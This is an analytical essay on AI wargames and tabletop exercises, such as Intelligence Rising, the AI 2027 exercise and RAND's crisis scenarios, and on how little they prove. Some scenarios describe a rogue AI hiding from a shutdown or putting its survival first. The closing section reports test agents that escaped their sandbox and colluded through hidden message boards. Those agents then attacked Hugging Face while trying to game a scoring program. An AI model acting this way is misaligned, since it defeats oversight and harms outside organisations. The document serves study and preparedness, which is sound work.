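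One of the most common events was the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) or secret algorithms. Victims often discovered near the end that they had lost the advantage they had spent the whole game building. The facilitators were surprised by how often one bloc led in research while the other led in cyber power. A theft on the last turn could then put both blocs in a position to build the most advanced AI.

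Good outcomes nearly always required cooperation between states. They were most likely when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and signed an agreement with strong verification. Pausing before the most advanced level also helped, although the facilitators call such caution "perhaps less realistic". In almost every game somebody championed safety, which was often useful but never sufficient. Even after a successful treaty, the facilitator usually rolled a die to decide whether the technology was safe.

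The paper gives few numbers for any of this. After each game, the facilitator was supposed to complete a form describing the main events and rating how much eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats, had featured. Forms exist for only 17 of the 43 games. Even those could have been used to count the games that included a cyberattack or a broken treaty, but the paper's list of storylines uses phrases such as "most games" and "quite a few", so a reader cannot tell whether a "common" event happened in 20 games or in 40.

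According to the paper, no team ever delayed deploying its most advanced system because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost all games. Yet in the facilitator's summary of one online game, China spends years validating safety procedures before full deployment. That game may not be among the 43 games, or the facilitators may not count this kind of delay, but it is hard to know without a record of every game.

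A larger problem is that the three facilitators also helped design the game and wrote the paper. They acknowledge that they steered stories in particular directions, sometimes deliberately and sometimes not. They also shared lessons between games, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

In at least 25 games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. At least 14 more games included a couple of such people. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good and many of whose members worry about AI. Knowledgeable players make an exercise more realistic, but if they arrive expecting a race between the United States and China, they did not get that idea from the game. Nobody asked the players to write down their expectations before playing.

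### Which storylines follow from the rules

When a rule makes an event likely, seeing the event repeatedly in games adds little evidence that it would happen outside them. Designers have to simplify, and such a rule can still be realistic. The table lists seven of the storylines with the rules that encourage them.

| Storyline | What the rules contribute | What the players contribute |
|---|---|---|
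| Teams steal AI secrets | Cyber power, secret moves and research worth stealing | The choice of target, and weak defences |
| Companies outpace governments | Companies race ahead unless governments act early | Governments' failure to act early |
| Several teams build advanced AI and disaster follows | A separate safety roll for each team, with one failure enough | The decision to deploy |
| Somebody breaks the treaty | A private invitation to each party to defect | The decision to defect |
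| China nationalises companies more easily | Extra checks for the American government | Whether to try |
| American elections disrupt plans | An election every second turn | How the new president behaves |
| Companies side with their own governments | Two governments with a company each | Pairing up without instructions |

The second row is the clearest case. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* explains that the designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, then reports that companies outpaced governments in most games. Government teams could have acted earlier, so their failure to do so is a limited finding, but it may show only that two actions every two years are too few.

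After an agreement, the facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it will comply, and usually at least one defects. This is partly because any one of several parties can break the treaty. If four parties each have an 80 per cent chance of complying and decide independently, at least one will defect in 59 per cent of treaties (1 − 0.8⁴), so most treaties would be broken even though each party usually complies.

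The separate safety rolls have a similar effect. If each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all are safe is 64 per cent with two systems and 51 per cent with three. A world with several advanced systems therefore looks more dangerous than a world with one before anybody has made a decision. Separate rolls also suit these games poorly because teams steal models so often. A stolen model would have many of the same flaws as the original, so the two systems would tend to be safe or unsafe together. A second independent roll then overstates the danger, unless the thief has lost or skipped the safety work done on the original.

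The rules on nationalisation matter because the paper draws on the results to suggest that governments explore nationalising AI companies and that the United States prepare the legal means in advance. In the game, an American government that tries to nationalise a company must pass checks representing opposition in Congress or a challenge in court. The checks are sensible, but they come from the designers' knowledge of American law and politics, so the resulting difference between the two countries in the game is not further evidence that the difference is real.

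The blocs probably came more from the players than from the rules. Facilitators presented the Chinese government and the Chinese company as separate teams, but their players spent most of each turn at one table and planned together. States also seemed to alarm each other more by building up cyber power than by building up armies, which nobody had written into the rules either. The facilitators suggest that this is because players can see an army growing but often discover a cyber force only when somebody uses it. Historians could check that idea against real arms races.

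In the online game in which China delayed deployment, a player's confusion about the rules changed the story. The Americans had spent six game years building an agreement to stop most research into more capable AI. Alphabet then openly broke it by pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this game means an AI agent with its own goals. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters, and the American president retaliated with nuclear weapons. Alphabet's player later explained that the research should have been secret, but that the rules for secret moves had been unclear. The list of events alone would suggest that a company's recklessness led to nuclear war. A player on the American team had also realised that another team's victory would be better than everybody losing, but felt that acting on this would spoil a competitive game.

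### A pace chosen for effect

The designers made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates. They wanted players to conclude that progress might be faster than they expected. They also chose a short timeline so that the world's politics would stay familiar. Five years later, they judged that the faster pace had been more accurate than their estimates.

This match suggests that the designers' median estimates were too slow, as many professional forecasts of AI were at the time. It doesn't show that playing the game produces good forecasts, because the designers set the pace before anyone played and chose it for its effect on players. The comparison also ends in 2024, when no company had built anything like the AI at the top of the track. The attacks, broken treaties and safety rolls mostly come after that point, so the match provides little evidence about them.

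Other parts of the model did less well. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* concedes that the game concentrated on large firms, while start-ups built many of the best AI products, and that it did not predict Sam Altman's growing role at OpenAI. The facilitators also found it hard to represent companies that release their models openly. Most players were young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America. The facilitators would like other teams to build AI games and compare the lessons.

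### Playing the rogue AI

Another widely used exercise comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. It grew out of *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario, in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass people. An imaginary American company leads its rivals by three to nine months and wants to win two arms races, against China and against its American competitors. The group reportedly ran about 25 tabletop exercises while writing *AI 2027*, and these shaped the scenario.

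About a dozen people take roles such as the American president, a company's leaders, its safety team, China or the press. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a later version that starts in January 2028, just after a company has built an AI that works like a remote employee. A facilitator runs the game. Somebody plays the AI, which is the largest difference from Intelligence Rising, where AI is a technology the teams own.

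Before play starts, a roll of dice or a similar random draw determines the AI's goals, which may match human values, conflict with them, or mix the two. This keeps the AI's player from choosing to be a villain, but the designers still decide how many of the possible results are dangerous. If four faces of a six-sided die produce a hostile AI, about two-thirds of games will have one.

Steven Adler, an AI researcher, was assigned an AI character that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which his character became more capable and better at training its successors. The scenario fixed the speed of that improvement, so no player could discover that progress was slower than expected. Adler points out that a real superintelligence would probably have planned better than he did.

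That admission creates a difficulty for the facilitator. The AI would be too weak if it succeeded only when its player had a workable plan, but if the facilitator assumes that a superintelligence would have found some way to succeed, the AI is as strong as the facilitator believes it to be. A participant quoted in a discussion of *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* wished the simulation responded accurately to creative strategies, but felt it was limited by the rulings a facilitator could make in a hurry. They also felt that a different AI game lasting 90 minutes had taught them about as much as one lasting more than six hours.

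The result of one session in Washington depended on such a judgement. According to *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, the AI openly turned against people, and the players had every server in the world unplugged. This took a few months, and by then a highly intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, most players agreed that it would probably regain power, so they judged that they had lost.

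The session identified a specific risk, that a shutdown might be too slow to catch every copy of the AI. Engineers could work out how long a shutdown would take and whether such a large model could run on a few hidden computers. The players decided by agreement whether the AI would then have won, which is harder to check.

*Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* is by a game designer who had tested The Endgame, a similar game for about 40 people. The Endgame's creator had dropped the European Union because the people playing it had little to do. The designer worried that keeping only the United States and China "perhaps presupposes conflict" between them, and they did go to war early in the game. The designer also wanted the AI in a new version to snowball in strength until it was almost unstoppable, because an even contest would be boring and a poor model of reality. Losing to that AI would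 therefore teach players the designer's existing view.

### A cautious America and a cautious China

One player has described two versions of the AI 2027 exercise with opposite outcomes. In the first, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI, and the humans won easily after it led an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible. The AIs won easily in the second, where China was the cautious and competent country and everyone else behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality.

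The player's explanation is that the United States had more leverage because it had more computing power and international influence. When it proposed a pause, China would gladly accept in exchange for a share of the benefits. When China proposed one, it had little to offer an American government that cared more about winning than about losing control. Even partners such as Brazil wouldn't support China's proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

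The comparison is useful because it shows that an AI takeover is not built into every version of the exercise, but it covers only two games. The AI's goals were drawn at random and may have differed between them. The second game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which gave China little time. One of the organisers thought that China could have bargained more boldly and wanted to try again. The safest conclusion is that the result for these players depended on which country cared about the danger, which is close to what the organisers had changed.

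In the second game, the American companies' safety tests missed the AI's desire for power because they mainly looked for outrageous behaviour, which this AI would not have shown. This smaller finding may be more valuable than the larger ones, since a company can check whether its own tests have the same gap.

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the other finding was that its factories become far more important as soon as an attack destroys data centres elsewhere. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips equals 20 months of Taiwan's output, so that each month adds 5 per cent to it. If missiles destroy three-quarters of the stock, a month's output adds 20 per cent to what is left. Anyone could work this out on paper, but the players had a reason to do so because missiles destroyed many data centres during the game.

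### The animal advocates' game

Nineteen leaders of the animal movement played a version of the AI 2027 exercise in Warsaw in September 2025. Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, had rewritten the exercise to test whether the movement's strategies would survive rapid AI progress. The game lasted three hours and had four rounds.

It opened in January 2029, with China spreading an AI-run system for farming caged chickens at home and across parts of Africa. The American government banned cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells. Advocates campaigned against the Chinese farms in Africa, but consumers cared more about cheap and reliable chicken. Newly rich employees of AI companies gave some groups hundreds of millions of dollars, then several of the groups lost their charitable status. One donor tried to assassinate the American president.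 By the last round the United States and China were close to a world war.

Every run of the exercise that Sentient Futures organised ended with the United States and China escalating. The runs shared a template in which the two countries were already rivals in a race, so the result does not strongly confirm what the facilitators of Intelligence Rising saw. The organisers would change the next game so that players had to spend more of their actions on animals and fewer on the race.

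The game also left little time for advocacy to work. Public campaigns can take many years, and one player said the animal groups arrived "woefully underprepared", probably without a proper strategy. Their failure in Warsaw is therefore weak evidence that ordinary campaigning will fail in the real world.

Some of the game's details are more useful. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked until the company had AGI and could replace them, and the government then ordered it to fire them. A movement that relies on sympathetic staff inside AI companies may find that those staff lose their bargaining power when the technology can do their jobs. Advocates could also ask a lawyer how quickly a hostile government could remove a group's charitable status. An ordinary planning meeting might have missed either point, but nobody held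 one of the same length for comparison.

### Players who changed their minds

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising were surprised by how much players' beliefs could change. Many players arrived confident about how AI would develop and left more aware of the uncertainty. They also came to see dramatic change as possible and to take computer security and computing power more seriously. The facilitators formed these impressions by talking to players during and just after the games. The 2024 preprint of *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* says that Mani and colleagues will properly evaluate participants, and the published version describes an evaluation that uses surveys and interviews.

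Such a survey could establish that people changed their minds, but not that their new views were more accurate. Suppose a player raises her estimate of the chance of a war over AI from 10 per cent to 30 per cent after watching one break out in a game. Her new estimate is better if the real chance is 30 per cent and worse if it is 5 per cent, but her survey answers would be the same in both cases.

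Experts disagree widely about the future of AI, so a person who arrives sure of one timeline and leaves unsure has probably improved. That isn't clearly true of people who leave with a more definite fear, because what they learned may depend on which scenario the organisers chose. In the two games with a cautious government, a player who saw only the first might conclude that a determined state can stop an AI race, and a player who saw only the second might conclude that it can't.

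Players also receive some guidance about what to conclude. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce Intelligence Rising, says the game will expose them to dynamics "representative of the future of AI tech development". In games, players often resisted a storyline in which one company became rich enough to control the future. The facilitators discuss this resistance under common misconceptions, although they acknowledge that the players may have been judging the market realistically. Facilitators who treat disagreement with the game as a possible misconception will tend to assume that players who agree with it have learned something.

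The facilitators' views changed too. They now worry more about a war over AI, and they are more accepting of China winning the race, partly because players acting as the Chinese government tend to take safety seriously. But most of those players were American or European, and the facilitators say such players are less comfortable portraying China than portraying Western governments. The facilitators' impression of China therefore largely reflects what Western players who care about AI safety imagine a sensible Chinese government would do.

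In Warsaw, one player left convinced that there was "a rapidly closing window of opportunity to influence the future for animals". Sentient Futures says in its write-up that the game is not a prediction, but it also advises advocates to prepare for sudden donations from AI wealth and to build relationships with AI companies. The advice may be good, but a charity deciding whether to spend money on it should look for evidence from outside the game, such as how employees of AI companies have given away their money so far.

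## Crisis exercises for governments and AI companies

A game of Intelligence Rising takes four or five hours, which is more than most senior officials will spare. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises take two hours and need no preparation, so RAND can repeat a scenario with many different groups. AGI here means, roughly, AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though RAND acknowledges that experts disagree on the definition.

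The method predates concern about AI. RAND had used it to study the spread of nuclear weapons before applying it to information warfare in 1995. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, the organization ran one exercise six times between January and June of that year, revising it along the way. Senior people from government and industry responded to a conflict in which Iran threatened Saudi Arabia.

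### A cyberattack in two turns

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025. Between 10 and 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting. Each player represents a department's interests but does not have to imitate anyone who has run it. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the players assume that politics, technology and the country's weaknesses are otherwise much as they are today.

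In the first turn, the players learn that a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted much of the country, and there are reports of similar attacks worldwide. The intelligence agencies do not know who is responsible. An expert briefs the players and answers their questions, and the players then discuss what the president should do.

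The second turn takes place a week later. The players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows what they want. The players advise the president again and look back at their earlier advice.

Although RAND also calls these sessions games, they are tabletop exercises, because RAND writes both turns in advance and nobody plays the attacker. A group that spends the first turn preparing for war with China gets the same second turn as a group that spends it calling the Chinese government.

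### Three suspects and three responses

In all four runs the players argued about who had attacked, because the answer changed what they wanted to do. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to stop China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agent spread. The United States would struggle to mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. Smith and colleagues therefore put rapid attribution, or quickly identifying who is responsible, at the top of their findings.

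Suppose the president's advisers put the chance that China carried out the attack at 50 per cent, terrorists at 30 per cent and an AI at 20 per cent. If they act at once on the most likely explanation, they have a 50 per cent chance of wrongly mobilising against a country whose help they need. Waiting for better evidence avoids that danger, but it gives China more time if it did attack, or an AI more time to spread.

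The players also looked for "no-regret" responses, the report's term for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The term understates the risks, because cutting off a data centre can stop a hospital or a bank from working, and the players said they did not know what wider effects their emergency measures would have.

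RAND had introduced much of this itself. In the first turn, it concealed the attacker's identity and invited the players to discuss attribution. The scenario also had the government considering a shutdown of digital systems, and the players asked for better ways to do that. The players seem to have made a useful contribution of their own by identifying the conflict between the three responses. An analyst could probably have found it without a game by writing down the best response to each suspect and comparing the lists, but nobody tested this by giving a similar group two hours to try it.

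The second turn also made waiting for attribution look wise, because players who had wanted to confront China learned that China was not responsible. If RAND had written a second turn in which China was responsible and had used the week to blockade Taiwan, the same players might have concluded that hesitating was a mistake. Smith and colleagues propose running the scenario again with players who already have a rapid attribution capability. Comparing those runs with the first four could show whether faster attribution, which players said they wanted, changes what they do.

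### How notes become findings

During each run, a notetaker records the issues that the players' decisions depended on, the capabilities they wanted and the "playbooks", or ready-made plans, they wished they had. The notes cover what the players asked for and what their discussion implied they needed. RAND analysts who watched the exercises then compare the notes from all the runs and write the findings. From Robot Insurgency, they identified seven key issues, seven main capabilities and five playbooks.

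Suppose the player representing the Department of Energy asks which power stations can run without a network connection, and nobody knows. From that one unanswered question, the notetaker might record three findings: an issue (which infrastructure is most vulnerable), a capability (manual backups) and a playbook (a plan for disconnecting power stations). The notetaker could do this even if no player mentioned manual backups. The analysts may be right that the government needs them, but the idea would then come partly from the analysts.

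When players can't answer a question, the government may have no answer, or it may be that nobody in the room knows it. Players who wanted a list of infrastructure to unplug fell back on the broad sectors that the Department of Homeland Security defines as critical. An office that sent nobody to the exercise may have a more detailed list. If a former deputy secretary has never heard of such a list, that is a failure worth fixing, but it is much less alarming if a junior analyst hasn't.

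Analysts made up most of the players. The report's table of participants adds up to 50 people, 17 of whom were current or former officials or their staff. Eleven of those 17 took part in the fourth run, which had no analysts, while the third run had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. RAND could therefore have compared officials with the analysts standing in for them, which would have helped test Robert Levine's complaint about "ersatz people". Smith and colleagues say in how many runs a given point came up but not which ones, so readers can't make the comparison. The comparison would have been rough anyway, because RAND adjusted the scenario slightly between runs.

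The points that only one group raised may be the best candidates for insights that the exercise itself produced. In one run, players noticed that an AI with such a hold on the world's digital systems would probably have compromised telecommunications as well. The other three groups apparently missed this, although all four had recommended large-scale coordination with companies, allies and civil society, which depends on messages that officials can trust. If each group has a one-in-four chance of noticing such a problem, four groups will all miss it about one time in three (0.75⁴ = 0.32).

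Disagreements can be just as informative. Two groups discussed what the government should tell the public. Some players wanted to ask civilians to help, perhaps by destroying machines the AI might use. Others replied that crowds would also destroy equipment the country would need for its recovery. Neither group settled the question, but a government can now work on it before a crisis, while there is time to consider which machines matter.

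### Starting after the failure

Robot Insurgency begins after people have lost control of an AI system, so it cannot show how they would lose it. The players never learn which safeguards failed or whether anybody ignored a warning. They can discover gaps in the response, such as unreliable communications, but the organisers chose the catastrophe in advance. The tabletop exercise at the bill-paying company had the same limit, since its author already knew about the fault in the off switch.

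Smith and colleagues acknowledge this choice. They write that it is unclear how a loss of control would happen, and that they decided to "lean into" the risk because it is so often described as potentially very large. That is a reasonable way to choose a subject for an exercise, but it means that the appearance of a rogue AI in all four runs is not evidence of how likely one is.

Some versions of the exercise get closer to the causes of the crisis by asking players what could have prevented it. In two runs of Robot Insurgency, this led players to discuss building shutdown switches into networked machines. They raised concerns about security and civil rights. For example, a switch that lets the government stop every delivery robot in the country would be a tempting target for theft. Some players thought the switches would have to be physical, in case the attacker controlled the software. An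 engineer could test that suggestion on a real robot, but it is still meant to limit the damage after an AI has escaped.

### Which findings recur across scenarios

A finding deserves more trust if it appears in exercises about different crises, and RAND has plenty of material for such a comparison. After about a year, Girven, one of the organisers, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, or about six runs per scenario, and described the purpose as "not prediction but preparedness". Girven also counted more than 1,400 hours of play, but that total adds up each player's time, and only the 52 runs were independent discussions. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports that RAND has since run "hundreds" of exercises.

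*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise in which China launches a $200 billion project to reach AGI within 12 months, after which an American company claims to have reached it and asks for government support. The players wanted to know whether either technical claim was true. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development, while those who worried most about safety were more willing to seek an understanding with China. The exercise probably did little to change these priorities, but it identified a question that research could help answer: whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead.

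*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus starts a pandemic. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance. Players facing a pandemic are likely to ask for that whether or not AI made the virus, so the finding reflects the choice of a pandemic scenario.

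In the seven games covered by RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China exploits American anger about AI and job losses, and the campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers played the president's advisers. They struggled to tell protest from foreign influence in time to respond, and saw that state and local officials might have to act first without clear information from Washington. RAND also concludes that hostile messages succeeded because their audiences already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. The games had no members of the public to persuade, so this conclusion reflects either what the players believed about public opinion or what was built into the scenario. A survey or an experiment with real messages would be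 a better test.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games about economic disruption. Players in nearly every game warned that AI could displace workers faster than retraining or unemployment systems could cope. The table compares these four scenario groups with Robot Insurgency and with three exercises that RAND's European branch held for officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

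| Scenario | Crisis | Needs that also came up elsewhere | Needs more particular to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency, 4 runs | A cyberattack, then rogue AI agents | Rapid analysis of AI systems; partnerships with AI companies; fast attribution; international cooperation | Shutting down robots; striking back at an AI |
| Two Moonshots, 6 runs | A race with China to reach AGI | Checking technical claims; a framework for dealing with AI companies | Judging how long a lead would last |
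| Viral Uplift, 10 runs | A pandemic and a race for AI-designed weapons | Better intelligence on rivals | Biological surveillance |
| Societal Warfare, 7 runs | A Chinese influence campaign, then physical attacks | Visibility into AI development; partnerships with AI companies; fast attribution; cooperation with allies | Federal and state coordination; public trust |
| Economic scenarios, 26 runs | Mass job losses and falling tax revenue | Independent evaluation of AI systems; plans for dealing with AI companies; international coordination | Emergency payments; new taxes |
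| European exercises, 3 runs | Criminal misuse of a state-backed model | Independent evaluation of AI systems; information from developers; international cooperation | Dealing with a national champion; deciding when an incident is a crisis |

The most common need is for governments to understand AI systems without relying on the companies that built them. It came up in some form in at least five of the six rows, although the crises had little else in common. Fast attribution was a leading concern in the two scenarios where players could not easily tell who was attacking. This concern arose because the organisers hid the attacker's identity, and players who know the culprit have little reason to ask for attribution.

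Even the recurring findings are less independent than the number of games suggests. All the exercises use RAND's format, Gregory Smith co-wrote the reports behind the first five rows, and RAND researchers were among the players in some of the games. Organisers who look for missing capabilities in every discussion will always find some, and the format doesn't make players choose between them or pay for them. A list that recommends both an AI evaluation team and backup generators for hospitals is little help to a minister who has to choose one.

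Some games may also appear in more than one report. One RAND report combines 26 games played from June 2025 to February 2026. Two of its five scenarios concerned energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula, and the others were called Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. Business and Civil Society is also one of the two economic scenarios in the table, whose 26 games ran from April 2025 to May 2026. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games played between October 2025 and February 2026. If all three reports share a finding, it may therefore come partly from the same discussions. These three reports and the four on single scenarios cover at most 96 games, so they leave out at least half of RAND's "hundreds".

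Combining the results of many games also makes unexpected failures harder to find. Analysts look for themes that recur across groups, but a failure that nobody expected may occur to only one group. For the economic games, RAND used an internal AI tool to synthesise the notes, and people then reviewed the result for accuracy and completeness. A reviewer would quickly notice an invented theme, but would be less likely to notice that the summary had left out a single remark, like the one about compromised communications, without going back to the original notes.

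### European officials and a national champion

The European exercises are a better test of whether the American findings hold in other settings, because the players were officials and the attacker was not a rogue AI. RAND Europe organised them with the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that each session put 15 to 20 senior officials in the role of cabinet members.

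In the first turn, criminals use an AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company means admitting a mistake and damaging a strategic asset. The officials can still pressure the developer, but they lose this leverage in the second turn, when a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, which anyone can download and run.

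The officials spent time debating whether they faced a routine problem or a national crisis, and afterwards they wanted to agree in advance on when a routine problem becomes a crisis. Robot Insurgency could hardly have produced this finding, because it opens with 26 people dead and a country in chaos, and nobody needs to ask whether that is serious. A government that practises only with dramatic openings may become good at responding to obvious emergencies but remain slow to recognise gradual ones.

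The conflict of interest over FlowGPT is also a more specific failure mode than a shortage of expertise. A ministry that has invested in an AI company may depend on that company to tell it how dangerous the product is, and may not want to hear the answer. The organisers wrote the investment into the scenario, so the officials had to work out what the conflict would prevent them from doing, rather than discover that it could exist. They suggested that governments could use public funding and procurement to obtain more information from developers. A ministry can make this a condition of its next contract.

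The officials also asked for reviews of how exposed critical infrastructure is to AI-enabled attacks, because they could not decide what to protect first without them. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, even with possible adversaries. The American players had faced a similar problem with China, but the culprit's identity largely settled it. The European officials still faced it even though they knew which model the criminals were using.

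### What AI companies disclose

Much less is public about exercises inside AI companies. Some companies have promised them in their safety frameworks, which explain how they will handle dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, recommended safety drills at least once a year. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 promised exercises to make sure the company was ready for incidents such as a security breach involving a model's weights. Such drills rehearse emergencies the company has already thought of, so even a thorough one would mainly train the staff.

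Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, describes a process closer to a search for new failures. Meta begins with catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, then works out how one of its models could contribute to them. The framework also describes workshops with experts, some from outside the company, to identify further outcomes and how they could come about. It lists the outcomes but includes no record of the workshops, so readers can't tell what the experts added.

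Like a premortem, Meta's workshops start from a disaster and work back to its causes. But they treat the disaster as only possible, and in the 1989 experiment it was certainty that changed people's explanations. Participants also consider how somebody could cause harm with a model, while in a premortem they would explain why the company's own plan had failed. An engineer told that the release had already ended in disaster might write that the team skipped a test to meet a deadline. Experts working out how someone could use a model to make a biological weapon have less reason to think of the skipped test.

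No leading AI company appears to have published a premortem of one of its releases. Some may hold them privately, as Miller and Rosenblum did in government for fear of leaks. Companies have another reason for secrecy, because if a failure listed in a premortem later harms somebody, the victim's lawyers will ask why nobody fixed it. Few of the top companies have published a plan for shutting down a model that resists human control, according to a finding by Guidelight AI Standards, which studies safety practices, cited in SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap*.

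In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through scenarios for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a reprint of the article, says they expect a cyberattack, probably one that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. The executives are imagining worst cases, but they are mainly concerned with how to educate members of Congress quickly. They also want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to afterward. They assume that Democrats would gain ground in the midterm elections and move fast against AI.

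This kind of planning has little to do with discovering how a model might fail. A company could use it to prepare an excellent briefing for Congress without learning anything about its safeguards. An honest briefing could still help the public, because legislators will need technical facts in a crisis. But a company that expects blame also has an interest in which facts legislators hear.

OpenAI told Axios that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" in preparedness exercises, and that it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. The statement does not include the number of exercises, an example of a scenario or any fault that an exercise uncovered. Anthropic declined to comment.

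Axios added that many industry insiders expect a major event within six to 12 months, but it didn't name them or connect their forecast to the result of any exercise. Its article described two possible kinds of disaster: a swarm of AI agents escaping from testing, or a person misusing an available model. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* focused its retelling on a rogue AI wreaking havoc. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens After a Major AI* stayed closer to the original and added a sceptical comment from the security executive Greg Notch, who called the idea of a swarm taking over the internet "far-fetched".

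### Plans that changed after an exercise

The clearest link between an AI exercise and a later government plan comes from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. On 13 June 2024 it held what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, responding to a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI system. CISA held a second exercise in San Francisco that September. In January 2025 it published the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI security incidents with the government and one another.

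CISA credited the exercises with helping to shape the playbook, and they may well have improved it. But they did not cause the decision to write one, because the agency was already planning to when it held the first exercise. Someone with access to the drafts could check the exercises' effect by looking for passages that changed after each session and asking the drafters why. The exercises probably led to a usable document partly because they dealt with a fairly ordinary security incident. Companies already knew how to report a breach, and the playbook only had to adapt the procedure to AI.

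There is less evidence that the other government exercises changed anything. Canada's Privy Council Office, which advises the prime minister, co-hosted a full day of AI scenarios in the spring of 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a research institute. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* thanks participants from government, academia and business for their insight, but this doesn't show that anyone changed their plans. Smith and colleagues recommend that the American government consider a long list of capabilities and plans, but they do not report that any official has since funded or adopted one. The only change they document is that RAND revised the scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion.

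No public evidence appears to connect a Day After exercise to a new budget or safeguard. Government secrecy and slowness may partly explain this, since the European report came out only in July 2026. Its recommendations are specific enough that researchers could check whether the German, Dutch and French governments each have a written threshold for an AI emergency and a team that can test a model without the developer's help. If one of them creates such a team, the officials who attended could say whether they asked for it because of FlowGPT or had been asking for it already.

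## The AI incidents of 2026 compared with earlier exercises

In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computer systems of real organisations. Earlier exercises can be checked against these incidents to see whether they described anything similar. But researchers had also written about loss of control before the break-ins, so an exercise contributed a new discovery only if it described something their reports had missed.

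### Seven hundred agents and a scoring program

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of an internal OpenAI evaluation in July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The evaluation measured how well models could exploit software flaws. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products and were supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may have been impossible, but the agents rarely gave up. They got onto the internet and found a way to leave each other messages.

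Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others pressed agents with little budget left to run experiments that would help the group, even though they risked failing their own tasks.

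In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI still gave this as a main cause in its August account. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automated scoring program worked so that they could pass the test. Many already had the right answer but expected the program to reject it because they had cheated to get it. They were wrong about the program, so the attack gained them nothing.

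OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled an outage in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance. The security team repaired the damage, testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several warnings the company missed.

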